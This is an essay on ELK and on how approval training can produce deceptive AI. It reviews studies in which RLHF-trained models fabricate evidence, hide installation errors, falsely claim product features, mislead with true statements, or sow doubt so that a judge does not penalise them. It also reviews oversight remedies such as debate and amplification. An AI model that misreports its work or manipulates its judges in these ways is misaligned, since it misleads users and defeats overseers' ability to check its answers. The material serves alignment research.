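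They illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI agent that installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent first installs some graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the error appears in the log. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r measures how much the person dislikes the concealment. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the person gives concealment a probability of p_H on seeing that log, the log looks worth

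1 − p_H(5 + r)

A visible error looks worth −4. Hiding errors therefore earns better feedback whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r).

In one example, r = 5, which puts the threshold at one half, and the installation succeeds half the time. A trusting person with a p_H of 10% values the silent log at 0, although the hidden failure behind it is worth −9. To this person, hiding errors appears to be worth 5.5 on average, but its true average is 1. Logging errors openly is worth 3.5 on average, and the person values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects hiding errors. With a p_H of 90%, the person values the silent log at −8, and RLHF selects open logging.

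Suspicion can also make the agent perform worse. If the installation has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. But the suspicious person assumes that silence hides a failure and values it at −8. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation with full logging, for an average of −2.5, because the person rates a visible failure above silence. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps, but spends the whole hour detailing the old work, so the adviser learns more about what the student did but the research suffers.

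This kind of deception depends on the judge not knowing how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the judge knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. A person who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and always suppresses errors would read a silent log as a failure. Likewise, if the vault's judge knew exactly how the AI picks its reassurances, they could discount the story about the scale. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since such a judge could score the policy without observing anything.

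They also tried giving the learning system a correct model of what the person infers from each log. In four toy settings with a simulated person, this produced the best policy in three where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the feedback could not show how much the person valued each of these two outcomes. They suggest that letting the person question the agent would help, but note that this raises the ELK problem again, because somebody would have to translate the agent's beliefs into human terms.

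Their analysis leaves out persuasion by answers. The judge's observations depend only on the state of the environment, never directly on what the agent does or says. They mention this omission and give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. The model could include such assurances by counting the message on the owner's screen as part of the state. The equation for J_obs would still hold, since it follows from the definitions, so a false message that raised the owner's estimate would raise the AI's score just as suppressing an error does.

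### Whether the simulator is trying to look good

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects to treating the two failures as the same. It describes the human simulator as a reporter that works out answers for itself, much as a person would, instead of looking them up in the predictor. On this view, the simulator gets hard questions wrong because it isn't capable of answering them. Some people think the simulator is a problem because the AI wants to look good to humans, but the post argues that the simulator has no such aim.

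The post supports this with a thought experiment that removes the predictor. Suppose an AI trains only on questions that people can answer, paired with correct answers. It might learn to figure out the answer or to predict what people think the answer is. The post argues that the first is more likely if the data contain no mistakes, because predicting a reasoner takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. But neither version could answer questions much harder than the ones it trained on, because it wouldn't have learned how. A predictor trained on sensor data can supply the missing knowledge. But if the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts, reasoning from the raw inputs may be simpler for a reporter than translating the predictor's knowledge. The human simulator is one of many reporters that might reason this way, and some of the others could answer slightly more questions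 than a person can.

The objection is right about the formula for imitation training, which rewards matching the label, not pleasing anyone. It also fits Christiano and colleagues' definition of the human simulator, which is based on what it computes. But only the reporter lacks the relevant capability. In ARC's examples, the reporter is attached to a predictor that has already worked out that somebody tampered with the camera. The owner who asks about the diamond therefore gets a wrong answer from a model that contains the right one, which is closer to being misled than to asking someone who doesn't know.

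Mistakes in the labels also weaken the post's case. A reporter that merely reasons in a human way will not make exactly the judge's mistakes, so it will match the labels less well than one that predicts this particular judge. The post partly concedes this, accepting that the more human bias the data contain, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict what humans think. Real data contain plenty of human bias, so training is likely to push a reporter that does its own reasoning towards modelling the judge.

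When discussing how to penalise inconsistent answers, Christiano and colleagues describe the human simulator in terms that suggest persuasion. They call it a "myopic" way of "playing the training game", which takes each input separately and tries to give the "most convincing-to-a-human answers" it can. This agrees with their definition when an answer can only be "yes" or "no" and carries no argument, because the most convincing answer is then the one the judge already believes. Once answers can contain reasons, the two descriptions no longer agree. ARC's pseudocode for the human simulator in the Game of Life has no step that accounts for how the answer will affect the reader, so a reporter built that way would never invent a reading from the scale.

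The human simulator and the persuasive oracle differ in whether the training score depends on the answer's effect on the judge. Neither needs a wish to look good, so whether the AI has one matters little for telling them apart. If answers that mention sensors tend to win approval, training can leave a persuasive oracle with a habit of mentioning sensors, whether or not it represents anything about the judge's feelings.

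The difference should also show in behaviour. Suppose the model learns that an expert in camera tampering has replaced the usual judge. A reporter that reasons for itself in a human way would give the same answer as before. A reporter that predicts the judge's belief would switch its answer from "yes" to "no" if it expected the expert to notice the frozen clock. A persuasive oracle might keep the "yes" and change its argument, perhaps by adding that the clock has been broken since Tuesday.

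### Scoring approval instead of exact imitation

Christiano and colleagues recommend moving from exact imitation towards approval, so that the AI gains nothing by predicting the judge's choice of words. A comment on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that predicting those words takes a fairly good understanding of how the judge thinks.

The proposed loss for an answer A is 1 if A is unambiguously worse than an alternative answer A′, and 0 otherwise. According to a comment under Christiano's post *A problem and three ideas*, the honest policy and the policy that predicts humans need to have exactly the same loss on the training data, which is most likely if judges penalise an answer only when the comparison is a "slam dunk".

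One weakness of this loss is that it almost never penalizes hedged answers. If the diamond stays in the room, neither an AI that gave this a 10% chance nor one that gave it 90% was unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues address this by having the reporter answer about one specific outcome, drawn at random from the model's predictions given the footage. In a specific outcome the diamond is either there or not, and repeating the draw many times recovers the probabilities.

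ARC's pseudocode for this more detailed version makes the reliance on approval explicit. The loss function takes five inputs: the footage before the actions, the actions, the footage after them, the question and the AI's answer. Since the judge's assessment can depend on the answer, the objective has the form of the second formula above, whereas the human simulator is the ideal policy for the first. Under this loss, a reporter that could persuade the judge might do better than the human simulator.

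How much persuasion this still allows depends on which alternative the judge sees. In the vault example, the judge starts out 90% sure that the diamond is there. Suppose the judge reads the false reassurance and the honest point about the clock side by side, and "unambiguously" means at least 90% sure. The reassurance raises the odds of "yes" to 18 to 1, and the point about the clock divides them by k. With a k of 30, the judge ends up about 63% sure that the diamond is gone and penalises neither answer. The honest answer lost this case by 77% to 95% under plain approval training, so the comparison has at least protected it. With a k of 300, the judge is 94% sure that the diamond is gone and penalises the false reassurance.

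The protection disappears if the AI gives the honest answer without its evidence. When the judge compares a bare "no" with the false reassurance, the odds stay at 18 to 1 in favour of "yes", so the judge penalises the honest answer. If both answers say "yes", the judge has no reason to penalise either. The loss therefore penalises a lie only when something else produces a good argument for the truth.

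A reporter can also avoid the penalty by making the judge unsure, which is easier than convincing the judge of something false. If k is 300, the judge is 94% confident that the diamond is gone. Suppose the reporter adds to its false "yes" that clocks in the vault often stop, and this cuts k to 100. The judge's confidence then falls to 85%. The judge still thinks the answer is probably wrong, but no longer considers it unambiguously wrong, so the reporter avoids the penalty.

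ARC's footnote about AIs that can talk people into doubt is about the critic, the model that points out how the judge might be mistaken, but the worry applies at least as much to the reporter. Christiano and colleagues don't mind if the critic often leaves the judge undecided, as long as a reasonable number of confident verdicts remain. But if a reporter can choose the cases in which the judge abstains, it can raise doubts wherever it lies, answer plainly everywhere else, and get a perfect score on the remaining verdicts.

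Their defence is to treat alignment as an "inductive invariant", by analogy with mathematical induction, where each case rests on the one before. Honest AIs help the judge evaluate the next, slightly more capable AI, which then helps with its successor. In the vault, an honest assistant could tell the judge that the clock works. This would restore k to 300, but the argument requires the AIs to be honest at every stage, including the first. An assistant that had learned to persuade would pass the problem on to the next AI. Christiano and colleagues do not go into the details in the footnote and say only that they hope the idea is plausible.

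Judges could get some of the benefit of approval training without reading the AI's answer first. They could write down what they believe and how sure they are, and a separate procedure could then penalise only answers that clearly contradict a confident belief. Differences in wording would no longer matter. Because the judges would record their beliefs before seeing the AI's explanation, the AI could neither persuade them of something false nor correct their mistakes. In the vault example, the procedure would penalise the true answer about the clock, because the judge, without having read the explanation, was 90% sure that the diamond was there.

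## What experiments show about convincing and true answers

### How often a student copies its teacher's mistakes

In imitation training, another model can supply the labels instead of a human judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels, including the mistakes. The researchers also had the correct answers, so they could check whether the student had learned the task or had learned to predict its teacher, the failure ARC called the human simulator.

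Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on new examples, and the ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches after training on correct answers. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

With models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, where PGR was usually about 10%. This is discouraging for RLHF, which relies on such predictions.

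Changing the loss to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels, greatly improved results on the benchmarks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

PGR does not show how many of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats, but on tasks with two possible answers this is easy to work out. Let w be the teacher's accuracy, s the student's accuracy, and A the share of examples on which they give the same answer. Subtracting s from A leaves the share of examples on which the student repeats a mistake, minus the share on which it corrects one. If e is the fraction of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats, then

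e = ½ + (A − s) / (2(1 − w))

In an invented case, the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, so the PGR is 50%. If teacher and student agree on 79% of the examples, the student still repeats 55% of the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues plot the real rate as curves over many pairs of models and give no single figure. Without the extra loss term, students often agreed with their teachers at a noticeably higher rate than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. In a handful of cases, the extra term brought agreement below the student's own accuracy. By the formula above, those students repeated fewer than half of their teachers' mistakes.

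A student that isn't simulating its teacher will also get some hard questions wrong, so a repeated mistake doesn't prove simulation. In the invented case, a student at the 90% ceiling could repeat up to a quarter of the teacher's mistakes without copying anything. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the benchmarks, though finding that moment requires the correct answers. This pattern suggests that the student first learns the task and later learns its teacher's errors. It also fits Christiano's warning that a small advantage for predicting the labels will dominate in a large enough dataset. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training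 on the weak labels would end in perfect imitation.

Later theory supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do and concludes that the student should not train for too long on weak labels. A student can outperform its teacher only if it sometimes disagrees with it. For regression, where the target is a quantity, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

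These experiments probably understate the danger from human judges. A language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing, which can teach it how people err, but on nothing comparable about the errors of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference and warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate. They also note that their student models had probably seen similar tasks in human text, which would make the right answers easier to draw out. Their work tests only simulation, not persuasion, because the teacher writes its labels in advance and no answer can change them.

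### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the much-cited experiment on approval training. It used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. RLHF then trained both models using automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, one stand-in had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

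Wen and colleagues paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after this training, with bonuses for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first stand-in and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

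The trained models' methods resemble the invented reading from the vault's scale. Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but people found the later version's inventions more convincing. In one case, the later version supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. The later programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

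In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in that study's code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the training software cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model, which supplied the stand-in verdicts, was never given the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the model being trained could mainly learn to argue better.

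They repaired the set-up with the general reward model, one of the three, by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended partly on the missing text and partly on either the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

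Wen and colleagues replied to the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* in its forum version. They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural.

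The reply is partly right about the judge, since an oracle's judge will often be unable to check an answer. But it does not address the fact that the model was also missing text. A model that never saw the relevant passage has no latent knowledge of the answer, so by ARC's definition most of its false answers came from a lack of ability. The story experiment therefore provides evidence about persuasion but very little about withheld knowledge. It shows that training can make a guess more convincing, but not that ordinary RLHF usually does so.

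The criticism has limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so the higher approval of wrong answers still holds for those particular models. They also did not retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

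### Claims that part from beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids the problem of missing knowledge by putting the answer in the AI's instructions. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In a simulated shop, a buyer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices of three options. The AI assistant can also see a list of features. In different versions of the experiment, the list showed that the cheapest option had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the buyer's immediate satisfaction.

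Where the list showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. Where the list did not specify, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. In one example with the other model, a buyer asked for a television with an OLED screen. The untrained version replied that the list did not specify the screen type for two of the options. The trained version described these two in terms a buyer would hope to hear about an OLED screen, saying that they "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

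To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues also put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question. They took the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief p, and recorded its claim to the buyer as y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would be the reverse of its beliefs, so the sign of r has to be checked separately. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had not become much more confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting what they knew.

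The shop experiment also helps to distinguish persuasion from simulation. A buyer who sees only a television's price can't be sure that it has an OLED screen, so a reporter that predicted the buyer's belief would usually answer that the screen type was uncertain. The trained model instead claimed that the television had an OLED screen, producing a belief that the buyer did not yet have, as a persuasive oracle would.

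Some of the harm came from literally true statements. Liang and colleagues used a second AI to flag *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, and estimated how much each tactic worsened the buyer's choice. Paltering worsened buyers' choices nearly twice as much after RLHF as before, and became more harmful than claims without evidence. The AI's flags should be treated with some caution, because human raters agreed only slightly better than chance about which replies contained such tactics. Paltering also became 57.8% more frequent in the shop but only 7.9% more frequent in a wider set of advice scenarios. The training seems to have changed behaviour most where misleading the buyer had been rewarded.

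### Whether truth has an advantage in conversation

Approval training is less dangerous if true answers are usually easier to argue for. In the vault example, an undecided judge favored the honest answer whenever its evidence shifted the judge's belief more than the false reassurance did. Two groups of researchers have tested something similar by having an AI argue for or against the truth.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each participant then talked with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version without its safety training, the second used the standard version, and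 the third used the standard version with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues used a quiz with ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, steered the quiz taker towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could win a £10 bonus. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

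| Persuader | Average shift towards the truth | Average shift away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: GPT-4o without safety training | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Costello and colleagues: standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Costello and colleagues: GPT-4o told to be truthful | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues: paid people | 7.8 | 7.8 |

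Costello and colleagues measured the shifts in points of belief, and Schoenegger and colleagues measured them in percentage points of quiz accuracy. Neither study found a significant difference between the average shifts in the two directions, except when GPT-4o had instructions to be truthful.

Honest persuasion by Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, from about 2.4 when people took the quiz alone to 4.7, and deceptive persuasion roughly halved them, to about 1.2. People followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it steered them towards the right answer and 45.7% when it steered them towards a wrong one, but this gap exaggerates the advantage of truth because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The balance between the two effects depends somewhat on the choice of questions. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out 12 questions that nearly everyone answered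 correctly alone, honest persuasion raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9.

The first conspiracy experiment showed one sign of an advantage for truth. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 8% that far. Many people came to think a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number gave one up almost entirely.

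The participants' opinions of the AI are more worrying for approval training. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments of the AI that promoted conspiracies as stronger than those of the AI that argued against them, and it raised their trust in AI more. Training on those ratings would have favoured the misleading AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people had picked theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against those theories was contradicting their judgement. An honest oracle has the same disadvantage whenever its judge already leans towards a false answer.

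The instruction to be truthful reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In about 15% of these conversations, GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy, and in some of them it started to but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect on belief was about two-thirds smaller than that of the standard version. An automatic fact-checker rated its claims 90 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 91 for the AI arguing against conspiracies, so much of the remaining effect probably came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A judge who penalised every false statement would still face this problem, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy.

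False beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. But the corrector has to know which claims were false.

The persuaders in these two studies followed instructions and had no training in persuasion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its academic partners tested what such training adds in a study published in *Science* in 2025. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises three experiments in which 19 models discussed 707 political positions with more than 76,000 people. Training on examples of persuasive conversations made a small model at least as persuasive as much larger ones. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion,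 and models told to stress facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

The same methods made the models less accurate. AISI warns that this does not show false claims to be more persuasive than true ones, since a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones. This is still a problem for a judge who rewards well-supported answers, because an honest oracle has to stop when it runs out of relevant facts, while one selected for persuasion can keep making claims. However, most of the political positions had no agreed right answer, so the study measured the accuracy of the supporting claims, not of the conclusions.

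All three studies measure only how strongly an answer can sway a judge, which determines how much a model could gain by misleading one. None of them followed a model through approval training. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also far behind current models, and more capable models might make better use of true evidence, false evidence or both.

### Stated probabilities and unstated ones

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from tests that gave models no incentive to mislead anyone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers and decisions are consistent with a single underlying belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including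 a probability, a yes-or-no decision and several bets at different odds.

Their method assigns each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and assumes that a model becomes more likely to act as z rises:

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x), and α and β are fitted separately for each type of decision. Smolin and Wilder infer z from some of the outputs and use it to predict the others. These predictions were good for the most capable models, and a single stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of inferring z from all the other outputs. For example, if the full inference ranked 90% of pairs of cases correctly, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly, where guessing would rank 50%.

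This counts against the idea that a capable model's stated beliefs generally have little to do with its decisions. But Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' stated probabilities were a much poorer guide to their behaviour, and Liang and colleagues worked with two small, older models. The measure of belief in their Bullshit Index may therefore be noisy, though noise alone would not easily explain why the gap between claims and beliefs grew so much after RLHF.

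A model can be consistent without being honest, because Smolin and Wilder infer its belief from its outputs, not from its internal workings. If a model based every answer and every decision on what a person would believe, its stated probabilities would predict its decisions very well, and it would pass the test despite being a perfect human simulator. The test could catch a model that acted on one belief and reported another, as a vault AI would if it planned around a photograph over the lens and then told the owner that the diamond was safe. But the prompts in this study gave the models nothing to gain from such a report. Smolin and Wilder leave open how well their method would work beyond single decisions of this kind.

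None of the researchers in this section tested questions that no judge can check, which are the ones ELK is meant for. They could score an answer only because somebody already knew the truth or would soon find out. Wen and colleagues had answers that readers had agreed on without a time limit, Liang and colleagues had the product list, and Burns and colleagues had the correct labels. The quiz came closest, because a third of its question pool asked about events two weeks away, which neither the persuader nor the quiz taker could look up. But the researchers could mark those answers after two weeks. If an AI's plan would deceive every camera and inspector, waiting would not reveal whether the AI's reassurance had been true.

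## ARC's remedies: better labels and penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and the breaker describes a world in which the same training would produce a dishonest one. The breaker wins if the builder can't find an inconsistency in the description, even if such a world is unlikely. The builder's early proposals improve the labels, and the later ones penalise features of the reporter. ARC aimed all of them at the human simulator, but they would also affect a persuasive oracle, often in a different way.

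### Labels from someone who knows

Labels improve if the person writing them knows what happened. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool someone watching the video, and then write the label. This works even if the operator is no cleverer than the observer. In ARC's example, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that predicts the observer's belief gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

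The breaker responds with a reporter that still uses only human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any person. It checks for all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9. It fails only when the predictor misses the operator's trick. The direct translator also fails in those cases, so training on the labels favours neither reporter. But the vault's AI may later exploit something humans don't understand at all, such as a fact about transistors that lets an innocuous-looking action corrupt the computer's memory. The thorough reporter then wrongly answers that the diamond is safe.

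An operator is also hard to persuade. In the earlier vault example, the honest answer beat a false reassurance when k > r × o², where o was the judge's initial odds in favour of the falsehood. An operator who taped the photograph over the lens might put those odds at 1 to 99. Even a bare "no", which has a k of 1, then wins unless the reassurance multiplies the odds by more than 9,801. For tricks that people can devise, the operator's knowledge probably protects better against persuasion than against simulation. The operator has no special knowledge of tricks beyond that range, so an argument about transistors would work as well on the operator as on anyone else.

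### Judges helped by AIs

AI assistants could widen the range by helping the operator learn more about the world. They might also mislead the operator, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In *amplification*, a person and some AI assistants break a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check, and their joint work trains a better assistant. In *debate*, two AIs argue against each other before a judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains the hope that each debater can point out a flaw in the opponent's argument, then a flaw in the defence of that step, until the dispute narrows to a question simple enough for the judge to decide.

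Debate is the most direct of these remedies for a persuasive oracle. In the vault example, comparing two answers exposed a lie only when something else produced a good argument for the truth. Debate rewards an opposing AI for producing that argument. If one AI invented a reading from the scale, the other could win by pointing that out.

Whether this works depends on whether a good reply always exists. The main theoretical difficulty is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which one debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the other can't refute in a reasonable time. For example, the argument might have a thousand steps, and neither debater can find the one that is false. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate avoids the problem for questions that break into subquestions in a sufficiently stable way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges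 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says the protocol is meant to reduce the risk of persuasive arguments that are hard for the judge to evaluate, which is very close to the worry about persuasive oracles.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title gives its main result, also reviews earlier work. In that work, short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate on a reading test. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Models trained through debate did less reward hacking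 (earning reward without doing what the designers wanted) than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's feedback. The paper leaves the effect of debate training on persuasion, sycophancy and deception to future work.

Christiano and colleagues set all these difficulties aside by assuming that debate and amplification work, so that the assistants study the world and honestly describe their findings as well as they can. They still find a failure, because gradient descent trained the predictor directly to make good predictions, and nobody had to understand any of the steps. They compare the predictor to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. A future version might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, the assistants run out of computing time before they have taught people everything the predictor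 has learned. The breaker then describes a reporter that reasons with the best understanding people could have reached within the budget. This reporter matches every label, but it fails when the vault's AI tampers with the sensors in a way beyond that understanding.

This counterexample separates the two failures. By assumption, nobody has misled the judge with a bad argument, so ideal debate would have removed persuasion from every question the assistants could explain. Training could still produce a human simulator, because that requires only a limit to what the judge can know.

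The builder's best reply is to use more computation. ARC's counterexample requires the remedy to be *competitive*, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the predictor without it. Without that requirement, the assistants might eventually catch up with gradient descent. ARC keeps it because developers under commercial pressure might skip a remedy that multiplied their costs. That fear is reasonable, but it is about economics, not whether honest answers are possible. No one knows how large the gap between gradient descent and assisted science would be.

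### Learning from how judges improve

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains and criticises a related idea that came out of a contest ARC ran in early 2022. Suppose that each judge in a series has more time or better tools than the one before, and that the judgements of the nth judge, H(n), become correct for large enough n. One could train an AI on labels from H(1) up to H(N) and hope that it extrapolates from the improvement in those labels to the correct judgements.

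The AI might instead learn to simulate an H(M) who is slightly better than H(N) but still misses some tampering. Attaching the number n to each label makes this less likely, because the AI then has to reproduce the early judges' mistakes on labels with a low n. But the easiest way to do that may be to model how the labels for each n were produced, and such a model could behave badly when asked for an n that no real judge had.

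Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something very similar on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model read a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to state whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s depended on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. In training, s lay between 0.5 and 1.5. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with an s of 0, stricter than any in training. The false-positive rate, their measure of sycophancy, was 21.6%, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Accuracy was 73.8%, against 51.5%. The model's results are averages over nine training runs. In six it learned to follow the description, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

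The result is promising for flattery, but it doesn't answer ARC's objection. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training included evaluators who rewarded the truth. The test measured whether the model would go further in the same direction. In ARC's hard case, every judge in the series would reward the wrong answer about the tampering. A description such as "this judge is not easily flattered" also might not stop an oracle from using arguments that convince careful people.

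### Adopting the best-predicting model

If gradient descent learns about the world more efficiently than people can, people might use it to change their own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method called *imitative generalisation*, which searches through possible changes to that model, estimates how well people with AI help would predict videos after each change, and keeps the change that gives the best predictions. A person who has adopted the new model then operates the vault and writes the labels, so the breaker can no longer point to knowledge that gradient descent found and people lack.

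The model that predicts best may not represent a diamond at all. ARC calls this *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. The search might discard the old nodes for "diamond" and "robber", or keep the names and change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. A person with such a model could then predict every frame of the video without knowing how to tell from it whether the diamond was still there.

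In the standard illustration from physics, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world as atoms, or people know today's particle physics while the AI represents the world as vibrating strings. ARC finds this picture useful but not very likely. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than human ones. For example, an AI might predict society from principles about the spread of ideas that never mention what any individual believes or wants. ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. Large language models already contain some structures that researchers can interpret and many that they can't.

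A question can have an honest answer even when the AI's concepts don't match people's. ARC gives the example of an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. If asked whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, it should answer "yes" if nothing unusual has happened. Its own model contains no lasting chair, but people explain why the chair looks the same by assuming that chairs persist. If somebody has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, "yes" is plainly wrong. Other cases are less clear-cut. Suppose people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with influenza after a party, the AI should answer that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. It shouldn't give that answer if somebody poisoned the guests.

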